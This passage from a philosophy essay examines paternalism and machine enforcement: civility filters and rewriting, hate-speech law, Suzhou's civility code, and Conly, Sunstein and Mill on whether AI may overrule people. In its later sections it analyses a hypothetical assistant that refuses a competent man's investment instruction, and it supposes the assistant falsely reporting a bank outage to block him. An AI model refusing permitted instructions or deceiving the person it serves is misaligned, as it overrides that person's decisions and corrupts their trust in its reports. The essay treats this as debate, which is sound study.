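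The right to do wrong gives no protection to murderers, because their victims have a right to live. Waldron himself supports laws against hate speech, so he doesn't think the right covers all bad behaviour. It gives speeding drivers very little protection either. A driver who does 60 in a 30 zone imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, even if he hits no one. He has a better claim on a private track, where he endangers only himself.

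### The dignity of victims

Welfarists can accept that dignity matters and still support prevention, because victims have dignity too. If people express their dignity by freely doing right, murder takes away all the victim's later chances to do so, while preventing it takes away only one of the would-be killer's ways of acting badly. Fear also restricts people who are never attacked. A woman who stays in every evening because the streets are dangerous may have lost more freedom than a system that blocked such attacks would take from anyone.

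Brownsword's own account supports much of this. His first condition includes protection against assault. He thinks that, at first sight, the conditions for existence should take priority over those for agency, though he says the point needs more thought. He also expects some utilitarians to reject his idea of dignity and count only the distress and humiliation that degrading treatment causes.

A Kantian will reply that dignity isn't a quantity to maximise, and that we may not degrade one person to spare several others. This is a good reply when the state wants to lock someone up because of a prediction, but a poor one when a machine stops an attack that is already under way. A bystander who grabs the attacker's arm doesn't degrade him, and it's hard to see why a machine that does the same thing would.

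Any one fast journey will probably hurt nobody, so the victims' claim to protection from speeding depends on how many people speeding hurts overall. If a limiter that drivers can't override would save as many lives as British researchers once estimated, the people it saved would have a strong claim against drivers who merely dislike it. But when the only likely victim is the driver, anyone who appeals to the victim's dignity has to explain why the driver shouldn't decide for himself.

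## Can a machine make people civil?

A law against murder succeeds if people stay alive, whatever stops the would-be killers. It is less clear what success would mean for good manners. If a phone turns a man's insult into a compliment before his sister reads it, she gets a polite message, but he hasn't been polite to her. She may still be glad not to have seen the insult.

### Showing respect

In *The Virtue of Civility*, the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun (2000) notes that moral philosophers rarely list civility among the virtues, although daily life would be nasty and sometimes dangerous without it. On her account, being civil means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness towards other people, and the purpose of the display is to communicate. Love (2017) calls this the Display Thesis.

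People can display respect they don't feel. A shop assistant who can't stand a customer is still civil if she serves him courteously, so a rule can require the display without requiring the feeling. If she is courteous only because her manager would otherwise dock her pay, the customer learns less from her courtesy, but she has still controlled her temper and chosen her words. If a machine automatically rewrites what she says, she does neither. By Calhoun's standard, a penalty can make people civil in a thin sense, but a machine that replaces their words can't, because they haven't displayed respect themselves.

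Love prefers a different account, in which we are civil when we dispute other people's ideas in ways that respect their intrinsic worth. Civility of this kind would be even harder to automate, because a sneer can contain no swearwords and a blunt reply may show that the writer took the other person's argument seriously.

A local councillor who gets 40 abusive messages a day mainly wants them to stop. She may not care whether the senders have reformed, are afraid of a ban or are still sending messages that a filter blocks. Protecting her is a different aim from making the senders civil, and machines are much better suited to it.

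### Abuse and equal standing

Jeremy Waldron, who defended a right to do wrong, also wrote the best-known recent defence of laws against hate speech, *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). The book grew out of lectures that Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, published two years earlier. His argument has four steps:

1. People need to be able to go about their lives confident that others will treat them as members of society in good standing. Waldron calls this confidence assurance.
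2. Assurance is a public good. Everyone helps to supply it, and people judge whether they have it partly from how their surroundings look.
3. Posters, leaflets and web pages declaring that some group doesn't deserve equal citizenship undermine it. They do more damage than spoken insults because they stay in view.
4. The law may therefore restrict them, as it does in Denmark, Germany and Canada.

For Waldron, the main aim of hate speech laws is to reduce the amount of visible hatred. He hopes they might also reduce violence or make bigots tolerant, but he doesn't try to prove that they do. A bigot's motive for keeping quiet is irrelevant to the main aim, so Waldron's argument seems well suited to enforcement by a machine.

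But if people use how their society looks to judge how strangers will treat them, a filter that removes every hateful post makes a town look friendlier than it is, and a newcomer may trust neighbours she ought to avoid. Waldron could reply that a law against hate speech is itself evidence of the society's attitudes. This is a fair defence of a law that citizens know about and support, but it hardly applies to a company's unannounced filter.

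Waldron also excludes much that people would call uncivil. He thinks the law shouldn't protect anyone from offence, and that people may ridicule each other's beliefs as much as they like. The reviewer of *The Harm in Hate Speech* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that he can keep attacks on beliefs and attacks on people apart. Waldron considers it fair to call the views of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, preposterous, but he would count publishing the claim that its politicians can't be trusted with public money as group defamation. The reviewer finds it hard to see how someone's social standing could survive ridicule of everything they believe. Software that enforced Waldron's distinction would have to apply it to millions of messages, even though careful readers disagree about his own examples.

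The reviewer thinks Waldron has misdescribed the harm, and that the real harm is the distress and humiliation of people who are abused in front of their children. This disagreement affects which messages a filter should stop. A vicious message that only its target reads barely changes how society looks, but it can humiliate her. Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, observes that arguments like Waldron's go beyond such immediate hurts to the possibility that hate speech sustains social structures that lower a whole group's status. If that is the harm, removing one insult does little by itself, and the case for removing thousands depends on evidence about how those structures work.

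### Laws made without the silenced

The main reply to Waldron comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism). He thought a majority could fairly enforce a law on people who opposed it only if those people had been free to speak against it. Suppose a state bans racist speech and then passes a law against discrimination in hiring. An employer who wants to oppose the second law on racist grounds isn't allowed to say so, yet he must still obey it. In *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy* (2017), the American legal scholar James Weinstein calls the first law "upstream" and the second "downstream". He argues that upstream bans can seriously weaken, and sometimes destroy, the legitimacy of downstream laws as applied to people in the employer's position.

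Waldron answers that with proper safeguards the loss of legitimacy is tiny and well justified by the gain. He would also limit bans to questions that a society has settled, such as whether people of all races are equal. Ronald Dworkin responds in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron* that a defect in legitimacy is hardly excused because it might have been worse. He also doubts that these questions are settled in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain or the United States.

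Ronald Dworkin's deeper objection is that Waldron confuses what governments owe people with what people owe each other. A government must treat every citizen's fate as equally important, but a private person needn't care about a stranger's children as much as his own. A government also may not impose an official view of what human dignity rests on. Dworkin's example is the popular belief that atheists can't be trusted because nothing grounds their morality. He finds this belief deeply offensive and thinks no law could be based on it, but he says he must accept "the right of others to hold me in contempt".

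He adds that Waldron mostly defends bans on the crudest abuse, such as comparing people to rats. Parties that want votes avoid such language and say instead that immigrants should go back where they came from, or that Islam has contributed nothing to the world's culture. A ban would have to cover these remarks to reach most of the propaganda Europeans worry about, but it would then restrict political opinions.

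This is a strong objection to banning public statements but a weak one to a filter that stops private abuse. A man who can't send threats to the councillor's phone can still publish his opinion of her, her party and women in politics. And a rule against swearing in a game is not a law. The objection would be strong again if a state ordered companies to filter political speech, or if a few companies carried nearly all of a country's political debate and chose to filter it.

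### Asking people to think again

Several companies have tried a gentler method, asking people to reconsider before they post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised trial on Twitter in early 2021. It enrolled 219,052 users who had each written at least one reply in English that the company's software rated as offensive. Half the users saw a prompt when they tried to send such a reply, asking whether they wanted to review it, while the other half saw no prompts. Those prompted could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway, and nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

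People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. They didn't reply any less often overall, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from taking part in conversations. Other users' answers were also offensive slightly less often, at 2.9% for prompted tweets compared with 3.1% in the control group.

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. When the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, 37 had become less offensive and three had become worse. The other 60 were as offensive as before, often because the writer had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swearword. This complicates the main result because the same software flagged the replies and later counted the offensive ones. If it gives a disguised swearword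 a lower score, part of the 6.4% drop came from people disguising their swearwords.

However, the prompted group sent about 635,000 offensive replies and saw only about 213,000 prompts, so most of those replies went out without one. Prompting every time might achieve more, but it might also teach people to click through faster, because users cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt and a smaller share of later ones. Fewer people in the prompted group went on to write five flagged replies. The difference is given as 12.9% in the detailed results but 20% in the paper's discussion. Twitter paid for the study, and all three authors worked for the company at the time.

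A prompt like Twitter's tells people that something is wrong with their message but doesn't help them improve it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggests better wording. In October 2022 they paired each of 1,574 Americans for an online conversation with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly selected pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early large language model. At every other turn, it offered that person three alternatives to the message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could choose an alternative, edit it or send their original message.

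The benefits went mainly to the partners. Those whose opponents received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on a scale of how understood and respected they felt. Their willingness to respect opponents in general rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in the longest conversations. People who had the assistant didn't enjoy the conversation more, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. The assistant didn't change anyone's opinion on guns. When the researchers contacted people again almost three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted.

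Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. Elsewhere they give the number of replaced messages as 899, exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate is uncertain. We can also learn little about abuse from the experiment, because the assistant made suggestions regardless of a message's tone and the participants had volunteered to talk to an opponent.

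It does show that words the sender didn't write can make a reader feel respected. On Calhoun's account, that respect can be genuine. A man who picks a printed sympathy card still expresses sympathy, and a participant who read GPT-3's suggestion and sent it made a similar choice.

Both trials are early results from single services or topics. More recently, in May 2025, Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, began warning users in real time about rule-breaking messages. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that warnings and time-outs reduced filtered chat messages by 5% and penalties following abuse reports by 6%. These are the company's own figures, published without a sample size or a description of the experiment. The reductions are similar in size to Twitter's, and as on Twitter, some users may only have learned to evade the filter.

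### Putting words in people's mouths

In March 2026 Roblox went further and started rewriting profanity automatically. The old filter replaced forbidden text with hash signs, which could hide useful messages, such as a friend's warning about a monster. Now "Hurry tf up!" may arrive as "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the text has changed, and Roblox can still penalize the sender for repeated swearing, even though nobody else read the swearwords. Roblox has published no results for the rewriting itself.

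This is the nearest thing in use to the insult rewriter from the test cases, though it handles swearing more than insults. It differs in important ways from a prompt and from deletion:

| | Prompt | Automatic deletion | Automatic rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what arrives? | The writer | The software decides whether anything does | The software |
| Does the target see the abuse? | Yes, if the writer insists | No | No |
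| Whose words does the reader see? | The writer's | Nobody's | The software's, under the writer's name |
| What does a wrong flag cost? | A moment's delay | A lost message | A message the writer didn't mean |

A prompt respects the writer's autonomy the most but protects the target the least. Deletion reliably protects the target. It restricts the writer more than a prompt does, but at least nobody believes he said something he didn't.

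Software that rewrites messages can misrepresent the sender. Suppose a tenant writes to his landlord, "Fix the bloody heating, you thieving bastard", and the landlord receives "Please could you fix the heating?" The software has removed an accusation of theft along with the rudeness. If the dispute reaches a court, the record will show a patient tenant making mild requests. Rewriting can also harm recipients. If the software turns a man's threats to his former partner into good wishes, she doesn't know that she is in danger and has no evidence to show the police.

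Roblox's notices remove most of the deception. They also let readers assume that a message without a notice is the sender's own, which protects the value of everyone else's politeness. If a service rewrote messages secretly, readers would have reason to doubt every kind word, much as a man under the God Machine would not know whether he had mastered his own anger.

Even with a notice, the software changes what the writer says. This matters more the further the new words are from what he meant. A player running from a monster has no time to approve a draft, and "Hurry up!" is close enough to what he meant. Someone arguing about immigration has time to review a milder version, so the service could show it to him and let him decide whether to send it, as Argyle and colleagues did.

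In political argument, rewriting also raises a version of Ronald Dworkin's objection. If a citizen's angry post reaches his opponents as a mild expression of concern, he seems to have taken part in the debate, but they never heard his view. Argyle and colleagues checked that the suggested wording hadn't shifted the topics people discussed. This is only partly reassuring, because turning a furious message about background checks into a lukewarm one changes the view it expresses without changing its topic.

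### Whose manners?

Before its trial, Twitter asked groups of five people to judge a sample of the replies its software had flagged. In 95% of 1,929 cases, a majority agreed that the reply was toxic. That is a far better record than the Greek traffic cameras', but at that rate about 10,600 of the trial's prompts were for replies that most judges would have found acceptable. An unnecessary prompt does little harm, but automatic deletion would have removed all of those replies.

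An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers trained on widely used collections of hand-labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Part of the problem came from the human labellers, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

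*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) describes a related fault. Its classifier gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores because "gay" had appeared so often in abusive comments in the training data. Such a filter can silence the people whose standing Waldron wants to protect.

Both studies are several years old, and newer models are better at using context. Roblox now sends uncertain cases to larger models for that reason, though its announcement gives no error rates for different dialects or groups. Better models won't remove the difficulty completely, because if civility is a display, it depends on conventions that both people understand, and these vary between families, regions and groups of friends. Two old friends may greet each other with words that would be an insult from anyone else. A service that applies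 one standard to everyone has to choose whose conventions to enforce.

### Suzhou's civility code

In September 2020, officials in Suzhou, a Chinese city of about ten million people near Shanghai, tried to measure everyday civility by adding a "civility code" to the app that held residents' Covid health codes. Each user started with 1,000 points. *Suzhou to modify its civility program* (Cang, 2020) reports that users lost 100 points for drunk driving and 50 for running a red light, and earned extra points for voluntary work. *Extra points for good behavior* (Fan, 2020) lists what officials hoped to cover later, including rubbish sorting, table manners, courtesy and behaviour online.

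Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the score would affect. According to Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws ‘civility code’ following online criticism* (2020), the police said that people with high scores would have advantages in finding jobs, getting into schools and using services. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020), they also said the score could be used as a "reference" for future warnings or punishments, but did not explain what that meant. After the public objected, the city's civilization office, which promotes good behaviour, said that joining was voluntary and that a low score would have no consequences.

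People quickly objected to the code, despite censorship. The sociologist Yu Jianrong asked on the social media site Weibo who had the right to set the standard of civility and quantify it, and who could deny citizens equal public services in its name. Others compared the code to the "good citizen" certificates that the Japanese army issued in occupied China. In Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents*, the Shanghai lawyer Ding Jinkun said the city could punish offences under existing laws, and asked why it would bother with scores if a low one had no consequences.

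The civilization office ended the trial on 6 September, three days after it began. It said that 5,861 people had signed up, that nobody had suffered for a low score, and that it would introduce an improved version later.

Ding's point applies to most of what the code scored. Drunk driving endangers lives, and calling it uncivil adds nothing to the case against it. The label mainly let officials attach further consequences to offences that the law already punished. Awarding points for voluntary work creates a different problem, because neighbours can no longer tell whether people volunteered out of consideration for others.

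We should also doubt the promise that joining was voluntary. One resident complained of having to show the city's app to collect children from kindergarten. A woman surnamed Mao told Sixth Tone that she feared officials would abuse the code. But she said such apps "all get you eventually," and that she would probably register, as she had with others that were never compulsory.

### The score that doesn't exist

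China has no single national score that determines what each citizen may do, as *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) confirms, though popular accounts often describe one. Suzhou's civility code was separate from the city's earlier credit score, which covered about 13 million people. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that more than 11 million of them were still at the baseline as of August 2018.

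China's social credit system is a loose collection of databases, most of which track whether businesses obey regulations. Its harshest part is a set of blacklists. One, run by the Supreme People's Court, names about nine million people who have defied court orders, and people on some lists can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. According to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, the central government told cities in 2019 to use points only for rewards, then began cracking down on local experiments at the end of 2020. Cities cancelled or quietly abandoned most of them, though a 2024 government plan still includes work on points as incentives.

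Some Chinese cities did score their residents, and their rules suggest what officials do when they can define good behaviour. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study of one of the 19 cities with such schemes, which the researchers call Meritown. Its 2019 rulebook had 124 rules for rewarding people and 265 for penalising them. Someone who abused a family member lost 50 points, which they could win back with 300 hours of voluntary work. Neighbourhood and village staff supplied much of the everyday information, such as how people disposed of their rubbish.

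About two-thirds of the penalties duplicated existing laws, while the rest let officials punish legal behaviour. The scheme also treated rural and urban residents differently. Rural residents were subject to 28% of the penalties but had access to only 6% of the opportunities for reward, while urban residents were subject to 12% of the penalties and had access to 48% of the opportunities. The most serious offences lowered a person's grade at once, and the largest category of these was political. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which Chinese law allows.

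## May a machine overrule people for their own good if it knows better?

In the test case of the overruling assistant, a sober and well-informed man tells an AI system to put his savings into a venture that will probably fail, and it refuses. Its designers can say the refusal is for his sake, whereas officials who dock a man's points for petitioning his local government can hardly say the same. Even if the system is a better judge of ventures than he is, Jonathan Quong would object that the refusal treats a competent adult as unable to run his own life. Other writers think that knowing better can be reason enough to step in.

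### People who defeat their own ends

The American philosopher Sarah Conly would ban cigarettes, shrink restaurant portions, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Most people have long-term ends of their own, such as staying healthy and having enough money in old age.
2. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that people often choose means that defeat those ends, and trying harder to think clearly doesn't cure this.
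3. Education and incentives help too little. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked, though probably most of them wished they didn't.
4. Sometimes, therefore, the only way to get people what they themselves want is to stop them from choosing freely.

Conly denies that leaving people to suffer for their mistakes shows them respect. If a man were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't believe a warning, she would pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary choices are like this. She also sees no clear point at which someone knows enough to be left alone, since motorcyclists who refuse helmets "sort of know" the danger without really taking it in. She judges interference only by whether it does more good than harm.

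She sets four conditions for a justified ban:

1. The activity must conflict with people's own long-term ends. Conly can't understand why anyone collects licence plates, but that is no reason to stop them.
2. The ban must work, both in reducing the activity and in achieving its further purpose. Banning cupcakes to reduce obesity is pointless if people eat layer cake instead.
3. The benefits must exceed the costs, including psychological costs.
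4. The ban must be the most efficient way to achieve its purpose. It needn't be a last resort, because people may sometimes prefer a ban to constant nagging.

Her easiest case is New York City's 2008 ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants. A year-long education campaign had achieved nothing, but after the ban the share of restaurants using these fats fell from 50% to under 2%. Nobody has a taste for trans fats themselves, so diners lost no pleasure. She is much more doubtful about a plan to stop poor New Yorkers from buying soda with food stamps, the government's vouchers for groceries. People enjoy soda, they could still buy it with cash, and they might see the rule as a judgment of poor people more than of soda.

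The trans fats case is easy partly because diners were hardly choosing trans fats, whereas the man with the savings is choosing his venture. If he has always wanted to run a vineyard, a small chance of succeeding may be worth more to him than a comfortable pension, in which case the investment meets Conly's first condition for being left alone. A review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes most of her examples for assuming that people put health first. It lists many who don't, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile and pregnant women who risk death to have a healthy child.

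The reviewer also doubts that the state may punish people for being imprudent. A reckless driver has endangered others, so the state can justify punishing him to deter other people. It is harder to justify making an example of a motorcyclist for failing to respect himself. But the reviewer admits that this objection leaves other methods open, including cars that won't start until people buckle up. Machines therefore remove one of the difficulties with coercive paternalism, because if an assistant doesn't make the transfer, nobody needs to be punished for attempting it.

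### How a Choice Engine would sell a car

Cass Sunstein accepts much of Conly's evidence about human error but usually wants to let people make the final decision. He proposed AI-powered Choice Engines in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea at length in *Brave New World?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025.

A woman who wants a car tells a recommendation engine her budget, how big a car she needs and what she likes. The engine adds up the costs of buying and running each model and ranks the suitable ones as "Good", "Better" and "Best". It might instead show only one, marked "Best For You", and let her ask to see the others. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but will save $8,000 on fuel over ten years. If she looks only at the purchase price and buys the cheaper car, she will be about $7,200 worse off after ten years, ignoring interest.

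Sunstein calls such costs "internalities", because people impose them on their future selves. The word is modelled on "externalities", the costs they impose on others. An engine could account for externalities too, for example by adding $100 for each ton of carbon a car will emit, and could let the buyer see the ranking with and without that charge.

He wants the engine to tailor its advice because measures that treat everyone alike often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to change behaviour more in people with good self-control than in people without it. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A label can therefore improve the average diet and still make people worse off, if those who needed no help eat less and those who needed it only feel ashamed. A ban has the same problem, because it also stops people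 with a good reason to do what it forbids.

Tailoring is meant to preserve freedom as well as welfare. An engine can leave a careful buyer alone, and one with data showing that a family has three large dogs won't push them towards a small car. Buyers can also reject an engine's advice, since no engine will have complete information about their tastes. Sunstein claims in *Liberal AI* (2026) that such engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting people's mistakes.

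Sunstein describes moderately paternalistic engines, which show an "are you sure?" prompt and require extra clicks, and highly paternalistic ones, which forbid people to choose anything but the recommended option. An assistant that overrules people is the second kind. Sunstein presumes that people should be free to choose, but he thinks strong evidence about their welfare can defeat that presumption. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he supports compulsory seat belts and pension contributions. He and Conly mostly disagree about how often the evidence is strong enough.

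That evidence is mixed even for cars. Sunstein cites a study in which buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in future fuel costs. But he also cites research in which buyers responded to changes in petrol prices, and research in which detailed information about fuel economy didn't change which cars they chose. Some buyers may care more about comfort or acceleration. If a choice engine treats that preference as a mistake, the more confidently it corrects them, the worse its advice will be.

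Sunstein concedes several dangers. An engine may know little more than someone's age and income, in which case its advice is hardly tailored. It may have picked up human biases from its training, or developed biases of its own. Its owners may care more about profit than about the buyer. He asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car and got ten techniques, including false scarcity and quoting monthly payments instead of the price. He wants the law to restrict options that are plainly worse than others on offer, as well as hidden fees.

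These dangers are hard to separate from the benefits. To protect a man from rash decisions late at night, an engine needs data showing that he makes them, and a salesman could use the same data to decide when to call.

### When overruling pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a welfarist has to establish before letting a machine overrule anyone. If an AI assistant blocks a man's bad investment, he gains 10 units of welfare. If it blocks a good one, he loses 30, because he misses a chance that would have changed his life. He also loses 4 every time it overrules him, whether or not it is right, because he hates being overruled.

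Let *p* be the share of its overrulings that are right. The average effect of overruling him is:

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 4 = 40*p* − 34

This equals zero when *p* is 0.85, so overruling makes him better off only if the assistant is right more than 85% of the time. Without the 4, the break-even point would be 75%. More generally, if a correct overruling gains him *G*, a mistaken one loses him *L*, and every overruling also loses him *c*, the break-even point is (*L* + *c*)/(*G* + *L*). If *c* is as large as *G*, even an assistant that never makes a mistake can't make him better off.

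The 85% refers to the share of overrulings that are right. An assistant with excellent judgement can still fall well below it, just as an accurate camera can flag many innocent drivers. Suppose people give an assistant 1,000 instructions, of which 100 are mistakes, and it correctly classifies 95% of the mistakes and 95% of the sound decisions. It then blocks 95 mistakes and 45 sound decisions. Its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but only 68% of its overrulings are right, and together they leave people 960 units worse off.

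Conly's fourth condition also requires overruling to do better than milder measures. Suppose the assistant warns the man instead, causing him 1 unit of annoyance, and the warning persuades him to drop 60% of his bad investments and none of his good ones.

| Share of the assistant's objections that are right | Overruling, counting the 4 | Overruling, leaving out the 4 | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
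| 75% | −4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 85% | 0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 4 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 6 | 10 | 5 |

With these numbers, overruling beats warning only if the assistant's objections are right more than about 97% of the time. A less effective warning would lower this threshold. If people ignore warnings altogether, as Conly thinks they often do, overruling only has to be better than doing nothing, and the threshold is 85% again. Much of the dispute between Conly and Sunstein is about facts of this kind, which researchers could measure for each type of decision.

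### Does the 4 belong in the sum?

Many liberals would reject the calculation even if all its numbers were correct. They accept that people dislike being overruled, but they don't think this dislike is why overruling them is wrong.

If the 4 stands for annoyance, the assistant can avoid it by deceiving the man, perhaps by reporting that the bank's website was down until the offer expired. He would be disappointed, but he wouldn't know that anyone had overruled him. By the same calculation, it would be better to raise people to accept such treatment cheerfully, since the 4 would then fall to zero. Most people would say both changes make matters worse. A welfarist can reply that lies tend to come out and destroy trust, which leaves people worse off. But on that view the lie is wrong only because it might be discovered, and the man surely has a complaint even if he never finds out.

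Increasing the 4 wouldn't satisfy these liberals either. A high enough number would prevent the assistant from overruling this man about his savings, but the assistant could still overrule him when the expected gain was larger. They think the decision belongs to him, so nobody is entitled to make it for him just because the total is positive. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, recognises this as an argument separate from welfare. The argument is that people may do as they see fit with their own lives, even if they will choose badly.

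A reviewer of Conly's *Against Autonomy* traces the disagreement to the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who only wants to promote promise-keeping should break a promise if this will get two other people to keep theirs, while someone who honours promises would still keep her own. Conly argues that restricting liberty in a particular case can sometimes be the best way to promote it overall. The reviewer replies that her examples mostly trade liberty for health or a longer life. If paternalists could restrict a person's liberty only to give that same person more liberty, they could justify far fewer bans.

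Medicine already largely follows the liberal view. Competent patients can refuse treatment even if they will die without it, and their doctors don't first work out whether forcing it on them would do more good than harm. The reviewer doubts that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences can justify such a firm right.

This argument shows that annoyance is the wrong measure, but not that the benefits never matter. The reviewer himself says that people should not always be free to make bad decisions about their own interests, so even he needs some way to tell when the stakes are high enough. He suggests that regulation should follow an ideal of the person, but that gives a designer very little guidance on when the assistant should make the transfer.

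### Mill's two arguments

Mill offered two arguments that bear on a machine that knows better, and it weakens only one of them.

Mill's first argument is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not apply to that person. This was a good argument against a Victorian official who had never met the person, but it is weaker against an AI assistant with ten years of the person's bank records. On a narrow question such as what a car will cost to run, good software can already make a better estimate than most buyers.

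Mill's argument is stronger when the question is what the man wants. Bank records may help an assistant predict that the vineyard will fail, but they are much less useful for predicting whether he would regret never having tried. Some knowledge of what a person wants may not exist yet. A woman may believe she wants a quiet house in the country and discover, while looking at one, how much she would miss her neighbours. If an engine had chosen the house for her, she might not have learned this until she moved in.

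Mill's second argument is that choosing develops judgement. He compared the mind's powers to muscles, which "are improved only by being used". A person who always does what others have arranged may stay safe and prosperous, but gets no practice in working out what is worth wanting. This argument does not depend on how much the other party knows. A better-informed machine makes the problem more serious, because people have more reason to leave decisions to it.

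In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), Brendan McCord bases his reply to Sunstein on this second argument. He accepts that a Choice Engine could get people better cars, diets and investments while keeping every option open, but objects that someone who follows its recommendations for ten years may lose the ability to decide without it. She could still reject its advice, but she would no longer have the judgement that made this freedom worth having.

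McCord distinguishes agency, which is the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, which includes working out for oneself what to want. An engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Eating ice cream at ten in the evening could be a failure of self-control or the best part of someone's day. McCord argues that the engine will inevitably settle such questions, and that people will slowly adopt its answers while feeling that they are becoming more rational.

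"Inevitably" is too strong. Buyers tell Sunstein's engine what they care about, and they could also be asked whether the ice cream is a problem. But people don't state most of their preferences, so the engine would have to infer many of them. Once its recommendations have shaped someone's tastes, her satisfaction with those recommendations is poor evidence that it inferred her original preferences correctly.

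Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing autonomy. Sunstein's favourite model for good paternalism is satellite navigation. A driver who relies on it may never learn the streets of her city, but most people would consider this a fair exchange because she still decides where to go. McCord's objection matters most when people let a machine choose their goals for them.

In one way, an assistant that overrules people threatens their judgement less than an engine that only recommends. A man whose assistant blocks an investment has already weighed it and reached his own conclusion, whereas someone who accepts a "Best For You" recommendation may never weigh anything. But if the assistant keeps stopping him, he may see little point in thinking the next decision through.

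### Does help from a machine weaken judgement?

McCord's main evidence is an experiment from the autumn of 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It divided nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups to practise mathematics. One used only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included advice from teachers and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms.

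McCord reports that pupils with the chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. He leaves out the group that used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. The summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* confirms that the 17% drop was among pupils who used GPT Base, compared with pupils who had never had AI help, and that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm. The researchers think the pupils who did worse had used GPT Base as a crutch.

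This omission matters because the experiment supports a narrower claim than McCord's. Pupils tend to learn less when they can get answers without thinking, but not necessarily when the system makes them think. Sunstein could use this result himself by designing an engine that asks a buyer to estimate her fuel costs before it shows her the figures.

McCord also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster. He also cites Fernandes and colleagues (2025), who found that people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. Both findings suggest that people misjudge how much AI is helping them, which is a good reason not to rely on their own reports, but neither shows that using AI made anyone less capable without it.

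Newer experiments come closer to testing that. In several reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people first solved problems with AI help and then had to continue without it. In a reading comprehension task with 168 participants, those who had used AI solved 76% of the final three problems, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more problems, which suggests they made less effort. Earlier experiments in the series found the same pattern in mathematics.

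A drop in performance minutes after losing a helpful tool isn't necessarily a lasting loss of ability, since some participants may have been annoyed or reluctant to go back to working alone. The finding is still awkward for defenders of Choice Engines, because people who want to reject an engine's advice have to be willing to do the work themselves.

Other studies found benefits. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants. Those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without any help improved by less than 2%. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI support that prompted disadvantaged students to plan and reflect but could not give them answers. It concludes that AI used in this way can help students manage their own learning.

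The results are fairly consistent if what matters is who does the thinking. But all of these studies of learning used school subjects or similar exercises, in which answers are right or wrong and practice soon shows people their mistakes. By contrast, most people choose a career or a pension only a few times in their lives and find out years later, if ever, how well they chose. They may therefore have less skill to lose, and gain less from deciding alone, than Mill's comparison with muscles suggests. His argument is more convincing for everyday decisions about spending, eating and dealing with other people, which people make often enough to learn from the results.

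### When people would rather not choose

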